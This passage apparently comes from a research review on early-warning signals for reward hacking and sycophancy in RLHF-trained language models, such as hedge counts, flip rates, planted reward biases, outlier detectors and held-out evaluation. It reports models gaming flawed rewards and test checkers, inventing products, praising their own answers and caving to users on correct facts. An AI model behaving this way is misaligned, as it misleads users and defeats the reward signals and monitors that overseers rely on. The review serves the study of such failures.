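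The bias against expressing uncertainty probably starts with human annotators. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in preference datasets that annotators were biased against expressions of uncertainty, and identified training on human feedback as a key contributor to chat models' overconfidence.

A policy that stops hedging may state its answers plainly, so a count of phrases like "I'm certain" could miss the change. Plain statements can mislead readers just as much as claims of certainty. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw questions about obscure capital cities with the opening words of an AI's answer, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time whether it expressed certainty or was a plain statement, but chose to look it up about 90% of the time after a hedge.

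### When admitting ignorance pays

Hedging can rise instead of fall when the reward changes. *One Bias After Another* corrected its reward models for a bias against uncertain answers. The corrected models generally scored uncertain answers higher than direct ones, especially when the reward model's own uncertainty was high. A policy trained on these scores should hedge more, and an alarm triggered only by a drop in hedging would miss excessive hedging.

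The closest example from actual training involves abstaining instead of hedging, under a programmed reward. In *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a small model solves grade-school math problems. It earns r for a right answer and b for "I don't know", which the program pays without checking whether the model could have solved the problem. If the model is right with probability p when it answers, an attempt earns p × r on average, so attempting pays better than abstaining when

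p × r / b > 1

The model started with p = 0.70. If r is 1, the break-even point is b = 0.70, and a slightly higher reward for "I don't know" can produce a model that hardly answers anything. Across all the tasks in the study, no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed in this way. Runs with a ratio below 1 usually did, though a few just below 1 avoided it because the model improved quickly enough during training.

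Early changes in these statistics can mislead, as the study's other tasks show. In one, the model judges whether a program is correct. Calling the program correct earns a reward without any check, but reporting a bug earns one only if the model supplies an input that triggers the bug. When bug reports earned slightly more reward on average, the models at first reported fewer and fewer bugs, in some cases almost none, before reporting more again.

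Bottman and Oblomkov compared eight runs on a logic task with a ratio of 0.95. Four runs checked the model's evidence and four gave rewards at random, with the same average reward at the start. The share of honest answers fell early in all eight. It then recovered to 68–85% in the four checked runs and collapsed in the other four, so an alarm triggered by the early fall would have been wrong in half the runs.

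### Why a hedge count needs a calibration check

Hedging can fall for a good reason. A policy that knows more should express less doubt, and the count alone doesn't distinguish it from a policy that has merely stopped admitting doubt. Suppose a policy answers 100 questions with known answers before and after training, and the number of hedged answers halves:

| | Before | After, with more knowledge | After, with only less hedging |
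|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Right answers | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| Wrong answers without a hedge | 20 | 15 | 30 |

The hedge count is the same in both outcomes, but the number of unhedged wrong answers falls in one and rises in the other. With 500 questions at each checkpoint, a rise from 20% to 30% would be about 3.7 standard errors. A policy could bring the number of unhedged wrong answers to zero by hedging everything, so the team should also count right answers with an unnecessary hedge.

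The check depends on hedges carrying some information about whether an answer is right, and the evidence suggests they carry a little. Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine chat models, mostly with prompts that asked the models to express how certain they were or to explain their reasoning. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, compared with 25% for guessing.

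Zhou and colleagues built their phrase list by reading the models' outputs, collecting 105 hedges and 76 expressions of certainty. They repeated the process six times before the matches were more than 90% accurate. They warn that the list may need changes for other kinds of text, which is a problem if the policy's wording shifts during training.

None of these results establishes a lead time for hedging. They come from comparing finished models or scoring prepared answers, and none includes measurements of both hedging and human ratings throughout a training run with a learned reward.

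### Flips and polite words

Measuring the flip rate, the share of correct answers that a model drops when the user disagrees, requires a second turn and questions with known answers. Counting phrases of praise or apology takes less work because it requires neither. But a model can flatter users without giving in to them, or the reverse. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) treats praise and agreement as separate behaviors for this reason.

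Models can apologize without changing their claims. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) found apologies in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges, 33.1% of replies to medium ones and 42.4% of replies to strong ones, without a corresponding rise in changed claims. When Grok 4.1, Qwen 2.5 72B or Mistral 7B apologized, it stood by its claim more than 85% of the time. Haiku 4.5 and two other models more often conceded when they apologized. Depending on the model, a rise in apologies could therefore reflect a change in politeness or a change in its answers.

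A phrase count can also get so close to its maximum that it has almost no room to rise. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged a correct answer.

### Agreement under optimization

Sharma and colleagues separated four forms of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear:

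| Form | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Feedback | Whether comments on a text become more positive when the user says they like it |
| Challenge | Whether the model abandons a correct answer after "Are you sure?" |
| Answer | Whether accuracy falls when the user suggests a wrong answer |
| Mimicry | Whether the model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem |

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" reports experiments that optimized responses against the preference model used to train Claude 2, with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Some forms of sycophancy increased with stronger optimization and others decreased. Of the four forms the paper studies, the easiest to track is mimicry, in which the model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. A script can search the response for the names of the actual poet and the one the user credited.

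The human comparisons help explain the mixed result. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses for 23 features, then fitted a model to predict which response people preferred. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, but truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred. Training on a reward learned from such data therefore encourages both agreement and truthfulness, and which effect is stronger depends on the test.

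Although some forms of sycophancy decreased, the optimized responses could have been more truthful. Best-of-n with the ordinary preference model gave less truthful responses than best-of-n with the same preference model when its input included an explicit request for the truth. Shapira and colleagues also found that a model agreed with users' mistakes more often after PPO training than before.

The clearest evidence that the direction of change depends on the reward comes from Blank and colleagues. They used 11 challenges to measure how often models flipped, or changed their answers, on 1,000 exam questions that every model had first answered correctly. The open model OLMo 3 7B flipped 12% of the time after learning from example responses and 32% after DPO. In half of its DPO data, Qwen3-32B had written every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B had written every rejected one.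 Qwen3-32B's flip rate was 22.5 times that of Qwen3-0.6B.

Training only on this kind of data gave a flip rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's responses counted as preferred, reduced the rate to 0.6% with the same prompts and training method.

Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the comparisons involved more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact, none with a model wrongly giving in. The flip rates of the two models that wrote the responses were more informative. DPO's implied reward reflects how much more likely the preferred model was than the rejected one to write a given response, so Blank and colleagues used the logarithm of the ratio of the two flip rates as a predictor. It explained 76% of the variation in the final flip rate across 15 trained models. A team can calculate this ratio before training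 starts, but it forecasts drift and doesn't predict when, or whether, people will find the policy worse.

### Different tests, different trends

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with three measures of sycophancy. These are the scores before and after preference training:

| Measure | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips from right to wrong answers | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
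| Agreement with the user's stated opinions | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Validating the user and avoiding criticism | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Sycophancy rose in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In Tülu 3, agreement with opinions rose by about 7 points while flips fell by about 6, so warnings based on these two measures of the same general fault would have conflicted. A rise may also have causes other than a learned preference. OLMo 3's rate of agreement with opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% over its final training stage, in which programs checked the answers.

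Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3's flip rate rose 20 points after DPO, while Yang and colleagues found a rise of 3.3 points. The higher starting rate in the second study doesn't explain the gap, because the odds of flipping rose by a factor of 3.5 in the first study and only 1.15 in the second. The tests were very different. Yang and colleagues used math and medical questions, with rebuttals that escalated from simple disagreement to arguments and citations. Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and mostly bare challenges. A team that relied on the escalating rebuttals could have missed most of the change.

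A flip rate also mixes two quantities, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. The lead is the log-odds by which the model favors its own answer over the user's, and the push is how much the user's claim reduces that lead. The model adopts the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. With a lead of 3 and a push of 4, the model would flip. If training then raised the lead to 8 and the push to 6, the model would no longer flip, even though the push had grown by half.

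In 13 checkpoints from five model families, Yao and colleagues found that training after pretraining multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20. When a prompt included the user's suggestion from the start, the trained models changed their answers less often than the pretrained ones, mainly because they held their answers more firmly. The flip rate on this test could therefore fall without any improvement in how the model weighs a user's claim.

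In conversation, the trained models gave in to challenges more than the original ones, but whether a trend was visible depended on how the user worded the challenge. OLMo-2 gave in to a bare "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" more often after each stage of training. When the user named an alternative answer, it abandoned all of its most firmly held answers at every stage measured, so that test could not show an increase. For Tülu 3, Yao and colleagues found that DPO lowered the rate of giving in to the bare challenge, which agrees with both other studies of that model.

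The flip rate can also rise because a policy is learning. Suppose a policy answers 500 questions correctly and drops 10% of those answers under pressure. It then learns to answer 100 more, but drops half of the new answers under pressure. The flip rate rises from 10% to 16.7%, even though the policy still drops 10% of its original answers. Blank and colleagues avoided this by using only questions that every model answered correctly. For a training run, a team would have to choose questions that the starting model already answers reliably and check that later checkpoints still do.

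Most of these studies have only three or four checkpoints per model, too few to show when in a training stage a change happened, and none compares flips with human ratings over a run. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) has a much denser series, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models, 504 of them from pretraining. Each test presents a moral dilemma with a verdict already given, followed by a user's opinion, a bare challenge or a neutral remark. The study measures how well earlier checkpoints predict the released model's response to the same pressure, but not whether they predict when people notice a decline.

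## Tests that try to predict or date the onset

A direct test of a warning statistic would record it during training, use it to forecast a drop in quality, and count how often the forecast came true. Abahana (2026) ran a small version of this test in *When RLHF Fails*, with AI judges in place of people. Other researchers have planted a known flaw in the reward so they could tell when the model began exploiting it, or have tried signals that require more computation than counting words.

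### A forecast from earlier measurements

Abahana used policies about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model tiny by current standards. The training recipes included DPO and PPO with various KL penalties, among them "aggressive" runs with no penalty. The policies answered the same 64 prompts at a series of checkpoints. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10.

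Abahana compared the answers to each prompt at neighboring checkpoints, which gave 1,920 transitions. A transition was labeled as reward hacking if the proxy reward rose while the Anthropic judge's score fell, which happened in 127 cases, or 6.6%. In one, the earlier answer named H&R Block and TurboTax as tax software, while the later one described "UberTax" and "LyftTax", which don't exist. The proxy reward rose, and the two judges' scores fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

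Abahana then fitted a logistic regression to predict the label from measurements at the earlier checkpoint alone. Its inputs were the proxy reward, the reward model's uncertainty, the KL distance, both judges' scores, the gap between those scores, length, repetition, distinct-1 and distinct-2. The regression was fitted on a random 70% of the transitions and tested on the rest. It reached an ROC-AUC of 0.821, meaning that a randomly chosen hacking case received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-hacking case 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

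At the threshold Abahana used, the recall was 0.789 (the share of hacking cases that triggered an alarm) and the precision was 0.167 (the share of alarms that were right). The test set had about 576 transitions, so these rates correspond to the following counts:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 30 | 8 |
| Everything else | 150 | 388 |

The model flagged 180 transitions (31%). One flag in six was correct, so a flag would be a poor reason to stop a run. That is still about 2.5 times the rate from picking transitions at random, and reading the flagged 31% would uncover 79% of the hacking cases. The model could therefore help a team decide which answers to read first, and Abahana recommends it for this use.

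The precision also depends on how common hacking is. If p is the share of hacking cases and f is the false-alarm rate, here 150/538 or 28%, then

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × f)

With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would be 41% if hacking made up a fifth of cases, but only 3% if it made up one in a hundred. Hacking is usually rare early in a run, when a warning would be most useful, so most alarms at that stage would be false.

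A good ROC-AUC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm either. Abahana also trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Its ROC-AUC was almost the same, at 0.813, but at its threshold only 4 of its 17 alarms were right, and it missed 34 of the 38 hacking cases.

### How much could noise explain?

The strongest predictor in the logistic regression was the Anthropic judge's previous score. An answer that scored one standard deviation higher had about 2.6 times the odds of becoming a hacking case. But the label requires this score to fall, and an answer that scored 8 partly by luck is likely to score lower next time even if the policy hasn't changed. A score that is already 1 can't fall. The label also requires the proxy reward to rise, and a low previous proxy reward increased the odds. Regression to the mean would produce both effects.

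An extreme case shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that training changes nothing, and that both scores are fresh random draws at every checkpoint. An answer whose judge score is at percentile u (as a fraction from 0 to 1) will score lower next time with probability u. If its proxy reward is at percentile v, the proxy reward will rise with probability 1 − v. The answer will therefore meet the definition of reward hacking with probability

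u × (1 − v)

Ranking answers by this probability gives an ROC-AUC of 133/162, or about 0.82, which is what Abahana found. The close match is a coincidence, since real scores depend on the prompt and many didn't change between checkpoints. But a ranking can evidently reach an ROC-AUC of 0.82 even when there is no over-optimization to predict.

The label is probably very noisy. When the proxy reward rose and the judge's score changed, the judge's score fell in 127 of 227 cases (56%). When the proxy reward fell, the judge's score fell in 99 of 221 cases (45%). The difference is about 2.4 standard errors, before adjusting for repeated prompts. Exploitation may explain some of the 127 cases, but many would have occurred without it.

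The random split made prediction easier too, because transitions from the same prompts and training runs appeared in both parts of the data. Hacking rates ranged from 0 of 512 transitions for DPO and the untrained reference models to 37 of 256 for aggressive PPO. Predicting from the recipe alone would give an ROC-AUC of about 0.75, and the regression's inputs, such as KL distance, could partly identify the recipe. A team monitoring a single new run could not use differences between recipes. Abahana acknowledges that the result may not hold for new prompts or runs.

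It is unclear how much the simple statistics contributed, because Abahana doesn't report a model that used only length, diversity and repetition. Length and distinct-1 had the next-largest coefficients, and longer answers and more varied vocabulary both increased the odds of hacking. More repetition *reduced* the odds, the opposite of the relationship a repetition alarm relies on. However, these inputs are correlated, so their individual coefficients don't mean much.

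Length alone was almost useless. Its correlation with hacking was 0.083, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Answers became slightly shorter on average, by 3.9 words in hacking cases and 2.7 words in the others. But the aggressive runs limited answers to 96 tokens during training, so the policies had little room to pad.

### Averages and individual prompts

In 3 of the 12 training settings, the averages across prompts never showed reward hacking, although some individual prompts did. Averages also hid cases in other settings. Between steps 600 and 1,000 of the aggressive PPO run, the average proxy reward fell and the average judge score rose, but on 12 of the 64 prompts the proxy reward rose and the judge score fell. Mean length and the average refusal rate could also hide problems on individual prompts.

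Some of these hidden cases are probably noise. If the 127 cases had landed on prompts at random, about 38 prompts would have had more than one hacking transition. Abahana found the same number, 38 of the 64, so this count does not support Abahana's conclusion that failures concentrate on particular prompts.

The averages aren't a reliable standard either, because in 14 of 31 checkpoint transitions one judge's average score rose while the other's fell. Collecting several answers to each prompt, rating each answer more than once and adding some human ratings would help distinguish a real decline from chance.

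### Planting a flaw to find its onset

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing the reward's flaw themselves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a training environment with a known bias in the reward. One AI judge grades each answer against a rubric, which gives a "clean" reward. Another checks whether the answer has a particular feature and adds 0.5 if it does. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the sum.

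Each run rewarded one of four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed format. Each run used either VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, or HealthBench, a set of medical questions.

To date the onset, Wang and colleagues required two signals to appear together:

- The average gap between the proxy reward and the clean reward must reach 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12. Since the bonus is 0.5, this means that 16%, 20% or 24% of answers earn it.
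- Among answers with a proxy reward of at least 0.99, the share that contains the shortcut, according to a pattern-matching rule, must reach 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%.

They smoothed both signals over five steps and found the first step that met both thresholds, for each of the 12 combinations. The most common of these steps is the onset, and the earliest and latest give a range. Six of the eight runs reached an onset:

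| Task | What earned the bonus | Onset step (range) | Early odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

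The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any onset. It is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, where success means a clean reward above 0.5. Onset tended to come sooner when the shortcut was more strongly associated with success. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, but with only six runs this is suggestive at best.

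The pattern fits the drift formula, since a feature that accompanies good answers gains from both the clean reward and the bonus. But the feature's initial frequency also matters, and the odds ratio doesn't measure it. Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity explains why the two remaining runs (blessings on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench) never began exploiting the bias.

An ordinary run has no clean reward, so a team can't calculate this odds ratio directly. It could use a small set of tasks with known answers to check whether early correct answers tend to be longer or contain less hedging than early incorrect ones. Any such differences might indicate which statistics will drift first, but nobody has tested this.

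CHERRL can't show whether a phrase count would warn of the onset in advance, because the researchers use a phrase count to help define the onset. Its results do suggest that a team would have to act quickly. In five of the six runs, use of the shortcut grew by at least 40% in the 100 steps after the onset. In the sixth, the shortcut was a fixed format, which took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of answers. The format may have spread slowly because it was hard to produce. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced it in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features.

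To find out whether the policies had become worse, the researchers tested the final models on a benchmark for their own task (IFBench for VerInstruct, HealthBench for the medical questions) and on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which an AI judge compares pairs of answers:

| Training | Own task | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| No added bias | 33.3 | 8.5 |
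| Particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Fixed format | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| HealthBench, before training | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| No added bias | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Particular words | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| Blessings | 43.2 | 10.7 |

All six policies did worse on their own task than the policy trained without the bias. However, two of the medical ones ended slightly better than the starting model, so a team that compared them only with that model would have seen an improvement.

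Arena-Hard scores often failed to show the damage. In four of the six runs, the policy trained with the bias scored higher than the one trained without it, or within 0.1 of it. The policy that praised its own answers on VerInstruct scored almost ten points lower on IFBench than with unbiased training, yet it had the best Arena-Hard score of the VerInstruct group. The researchers suspect that some shortcuts also raise scores from the benchmark's AI judge. A general benchmark with an AI judge is therefore a risky substitute for human evaluation when checking whether a warning was correct.

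### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for the onset in a run's log. It is given the step number, prompt, answer, proxy reward and rubric, but not the clean reward or the planted bias. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, writes code to count it and then narrows down the onset step.

The better of two versions dated all six onsets. Four of its dates fell inside the reference ranges, and the other two missed by 5 and 6 steps. Its errors relative to the onset steps in the table above totaled 120 steps. The fixed format, whose reference range is 142 steps wide, accounted for 82 of those. General coding agents given the same logs also detected reward hacking in all six runs, but each agent's errors totaled between 198 and 420 steps. One agent dated the self-praise on HealthBench to step 158 instead of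 460.

Simpler monitors did much worse. In these, a language model read three answers, with the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. It had no tools and didn't compare steps. These monitors missed all three HealthBench runs, and showing them the proxy reward didn't help. A polite closing line in a medical answer becomes suspicious only when it starts appearing in most answers.

Counts are good at detecting changes in word use. In the VerInstruct run that rewarded particular words, the agent's alerts described repeated use of "empower", which comparing word frequencies in early and late answers would probably also have revealed. The agent's main advantage is that nobody has to tell it what to count. A team could run such an agent occasionally to suggest features, then count those features at every checkpoint using almost no compute.

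These results don't show that the agent can give early warning. It read logs of finished runs, so it could compare the first answers with late ones that were full of the shortcut. An agent reading the VerInstruct log at step 120 would have had far less evidence. Reward hacking had also occurred in every log the agent received, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. An obvious first step toward measuring that rate would have been to test the agent on the two runs without an onset.

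### Held-out evaluation

The simplest alternative to behavioral statistics is to test the policy regularly on a benchmark it doesn't train on. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for companies that run many training jobs on shared hardware. The rule stops a job after two consecutive drops in its evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. In the paper's main test, it stopped 99.3% of the runs with reward hacking and 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped jobs when the training loss leveled off stopped 38.3% of the runs with reward hacking, with a false-alarm rate of 24.7%.

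The researchers simulated all of these runs, generating the scores from formulas without a language model. In 60% of the reinforcement learning jobs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell, while in the rest it kept rising. They made the training loss level off at similar points in both groups, so the loss rule could barely distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing step is to try the rule on records of real training.

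The simulation also left out runs in which quality levels off without falling, which seem to be common with an ordinary KL penalty. By default, the researchers evaluated each job after every 15% of its training, which gives six scores before the end. If quality stayed flat and the scores varied only by chance, about half of these runs would contain two drops in a row. Stopping them would do little harm to the final model, but the alarms wouldn't indicate over-optimization. Even with the simulated curves, at the highest noise level the researchers tried, the false-alarm rate rose to 14% and the rule caught only 70% of the bad runs.

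The rule is designed to trigger after quality peaks. If quality peaks 60% of the way through training and the score drops at 75% and again at 90%, the alarm comes at the second drop, which is 1.5 times the peak step. Since the rule keeps the best checkpoint, a late alarm mostly wastes computing time.

More frequent evaluation reduces this waste. In the simulation, evaluating every 5% of the run avoided 24% of the planned computation, compared with less than 1% when evaluating every 30%. Finding a benchmark that reflects what people want is a more serious problem. CHERRL showed with Arena-Hard that a benchmark can miss the behavior that the policy has learned to exploit.

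### Outliers inside a reward model

A reward model represents each response as a list of numbers before it calculates a score. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model to discard as much information as possible from this representation while still predicting people's preferences. The representations of over-optimized responses tended to lie far from those of the starting model's responses. GPT-4 had identified the over-optimized responses by looking for excessive caution, answers that missed the user's intent, and repetitive or meaningless text.

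Their warning signal, the cluster separation index, groups the policy's responses into clusters and measures how far each cluster's center is from the nearest response by the starting model:

CSI = Σ (responses in the cluster × distance)

In a run that used an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The index can therefore monitor a policy trained on a different reward model, but calculating it requires training an InfoRM model. In ordinary reward models, outliers were not strongly linked to over-optimization. The researchers acknowledge that the index lags somewhat and requires generating and processing a set of test responses.

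The follow-up study, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced this index with one that is easier to interpret. It calculates the squared distance of each response from the starting model's average,

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

where s is the response's representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's representations. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where the starting model's responses hardly vary. If those responses follow a normal distribution, about 1% of them will exceed the cutoff for a 1% significance test. The warning signal is the share of the policy's responses that exceed it.

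This gives the signal a natural baseline, which raw length doesn't have. If the policy hasn't changed, a sample of 500 responses should contain about five outliers. But the baseline assumes normality, so a team should check it on fresh responses from the starting model.

The researchers tested the approach with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and checked the outlier pattern on 15 datasets. With ordinary reward models, the share of outliers was low early in training and then rose sharply. GPT-4 also judged the policies to be much worse late in training, but the researchers don't report which change came first.

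They also don't compare the signal with simple counts, even though GPT-4's checklist included caution and repetition, which are easy to count. If refusal and repetition rates rose at the same time as the share of outliers, most teams would have little reason to train a special reward model. The outlier signal would be more useful for detecting failures that nobody had thought to count.

### Estimating behavior too rare to observe

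Counts are uninformative while a behavior rarely appears in samples. EleutherAI, a research group, tried to estimate the probability of such behavior with importance sampling, which deliberately oversamples rare cases and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

The tests used coding problems with flawed checkers, which a model could trick into accepting a wrong program. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on successful exploits and had it write out its reasoning. They gave the opening words of this reasoning to the original model and let it continue. If y is the opening, the estimated exploit rate is the average of

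(1 if the result is an exploit, otherwise 0) × p(y) / q(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the original model would write y, and q(y) is the probability that the fine-tuned copy would. An opening that the original model would almost never write gets very little weight.

Early in training, the estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low. At the first checkpoint, the estimated rate was 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. The method assumes that a model reasons about an exploit before using it, but most of the early exploits looked accidental. At one early checkpoint, the reasoning contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in 62.5% of 56 successful exploits. At a later checkpoint, this was true of only 17% of 192. Counting suspicious words would therefore also have missed most of the early cases.

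The researchers used estimates from the first few checkpoints to predict whether each type of exploit would eventually appear in more than 10% of attempts. The slope of the estimates was more informative than their level, and it perfectly separated the 6 cases that crossed this threshold from the 10 that didn't. But 8 of those 10 came from control training that didn't teach exploits at all, and EleutherAI considers the task too easy. The subject models also learned from examples, without reinforcement learning or a learned reward.

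The method's main drawback is that it needs an additional fine-tuned copy, which requires examples of the behavior in advance. But it can reveal a trend that ordinary sampling would miss. If 3 in 10,000 outputs were exploits, a sample of 500 would contain none about 86% of the time.

### Predicting the onset before training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict, before a run begins, when reward hacking will take over. They define the onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs are hacks, which is a much later point than in CHERRL. Their tasks are coding problems with flawed tests, so a program can label each output as correct, a hack or something else.

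The simulator tracks the probability of each label for every problem. At each step it draws some outputs, checks which earned rewards, and adjusts the probabilities for all problems, because a hack that earns a reward on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The researchers fitted these adjustments to ten runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then simulated eight training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model and compared the results with ten real runs of each recipe.

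The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict the median of the other five gave a larger error, 23.5%, and a lower correlation, 0.67.

The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model, so the simulator saves compute once it replaces three large runs. It also needs measurements of the starting model's behavior on every problem. For the main set of tasks, the researchers sampled 1,024 outputs for each of 992 problems, or about a million in total. After that, testing another recipe takes almost no compute. When they used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings.

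Deng and colleagues haven't tested the simulator with a learned reward. Applying it there would require a way to label the unwanted behavior with little compute. A phrase count or a small refusal classifier might be enough, but the team would still have to know which behavior to label.

In their real runs, a model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset sooner. The onset came earlier when training drew more outputs per problem or started with easy problems. It also varied considerably between runs with an identical recipe, so a lead time measured in one run is only a rough guide to the next.

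## Reports from deployed systems

Users complain publicly about released models, so their complaints show when they noticed a problem. Three episodes with OpenAI's ChatGPT allow at least a rough comparison between what users noticed and what a count of the behavior showed or could have shown.

### The 2023 argument over whether ChatGPT got worse

By the middle of 2023, many enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had deteriorated since its release in March. OpenAI denied degrading it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on the same questions. One task was to decide whether a number is prime. Another was to count the "happy numbers" in an interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.

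| Model and task | Accuracy, March → June | Mean answer length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, primes | 84.0% → 51.1% | 638.3 → 3.9 |
| GPT-4, happy numbers | 83.6% → 35.2% | 2,163.5 → 10.0 |
| GPT-3.5, primes | 49.6% → 76.2% | Up 22% |
| GPT-3.5, happy numbers | 30.6% → 48.2% | Up more than 60% |

Length always changed in the same direction as accuracy, so an alarm triggered only by longer responses would have missed both declines in accuracy and gone off during an improvement. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version of GPT-4 gave only an answer. Without that request, GPT-4's accuracy on primes was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, so most of the drop with the original prompts came from the missing steps.

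It is harder to tell whether GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics, because the first version of the study tested only prime numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers for their reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On a test containing only primes, that change looks like a collapse in accuracy. They also objected that the study marked programs as failures when GPT-4 added text around the code, without checking whether the code was correct. They thought the model's behavior had changed but saw no evidence that it had lost any capability.

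Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites, and the prime results in the table come from this balanced set. The March version classified most of the primes and composites correctly, which seems to contradict the reply. The choice of composites may explain the conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95% of those have a factor below 30, and more than half are even. A model could rule out most of them with one or two easy checks and still label every harder composite prime.

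The complaints are also difficult to interpret. Skeptics suggested that people notice more of a chatbot's flaws the longer they use it. If so, users can start to notice problems even when the model hasn't declined. A change in behavior can also break a carefully tuned prompt, even if the model is no worse for other users. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was improving. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what the updates had changed, so this episode can't be linked to over-optimization.

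### GPT-4o in April 2025

Much more is known about the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, mainly from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began rolling it out on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours.

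The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Training may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

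Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, as did the A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. OpenAI released it anyway because users had reacted well to it.

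Those A/B tests were a weak check on this flaw because they measured whether users liked the responses, which is close to what the new reward measured. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery should do well on both. Similarly, the experiment by Dubois and colleagues showed no decline when one GPT-4 prompt supplied both the training labels and the final judgments.

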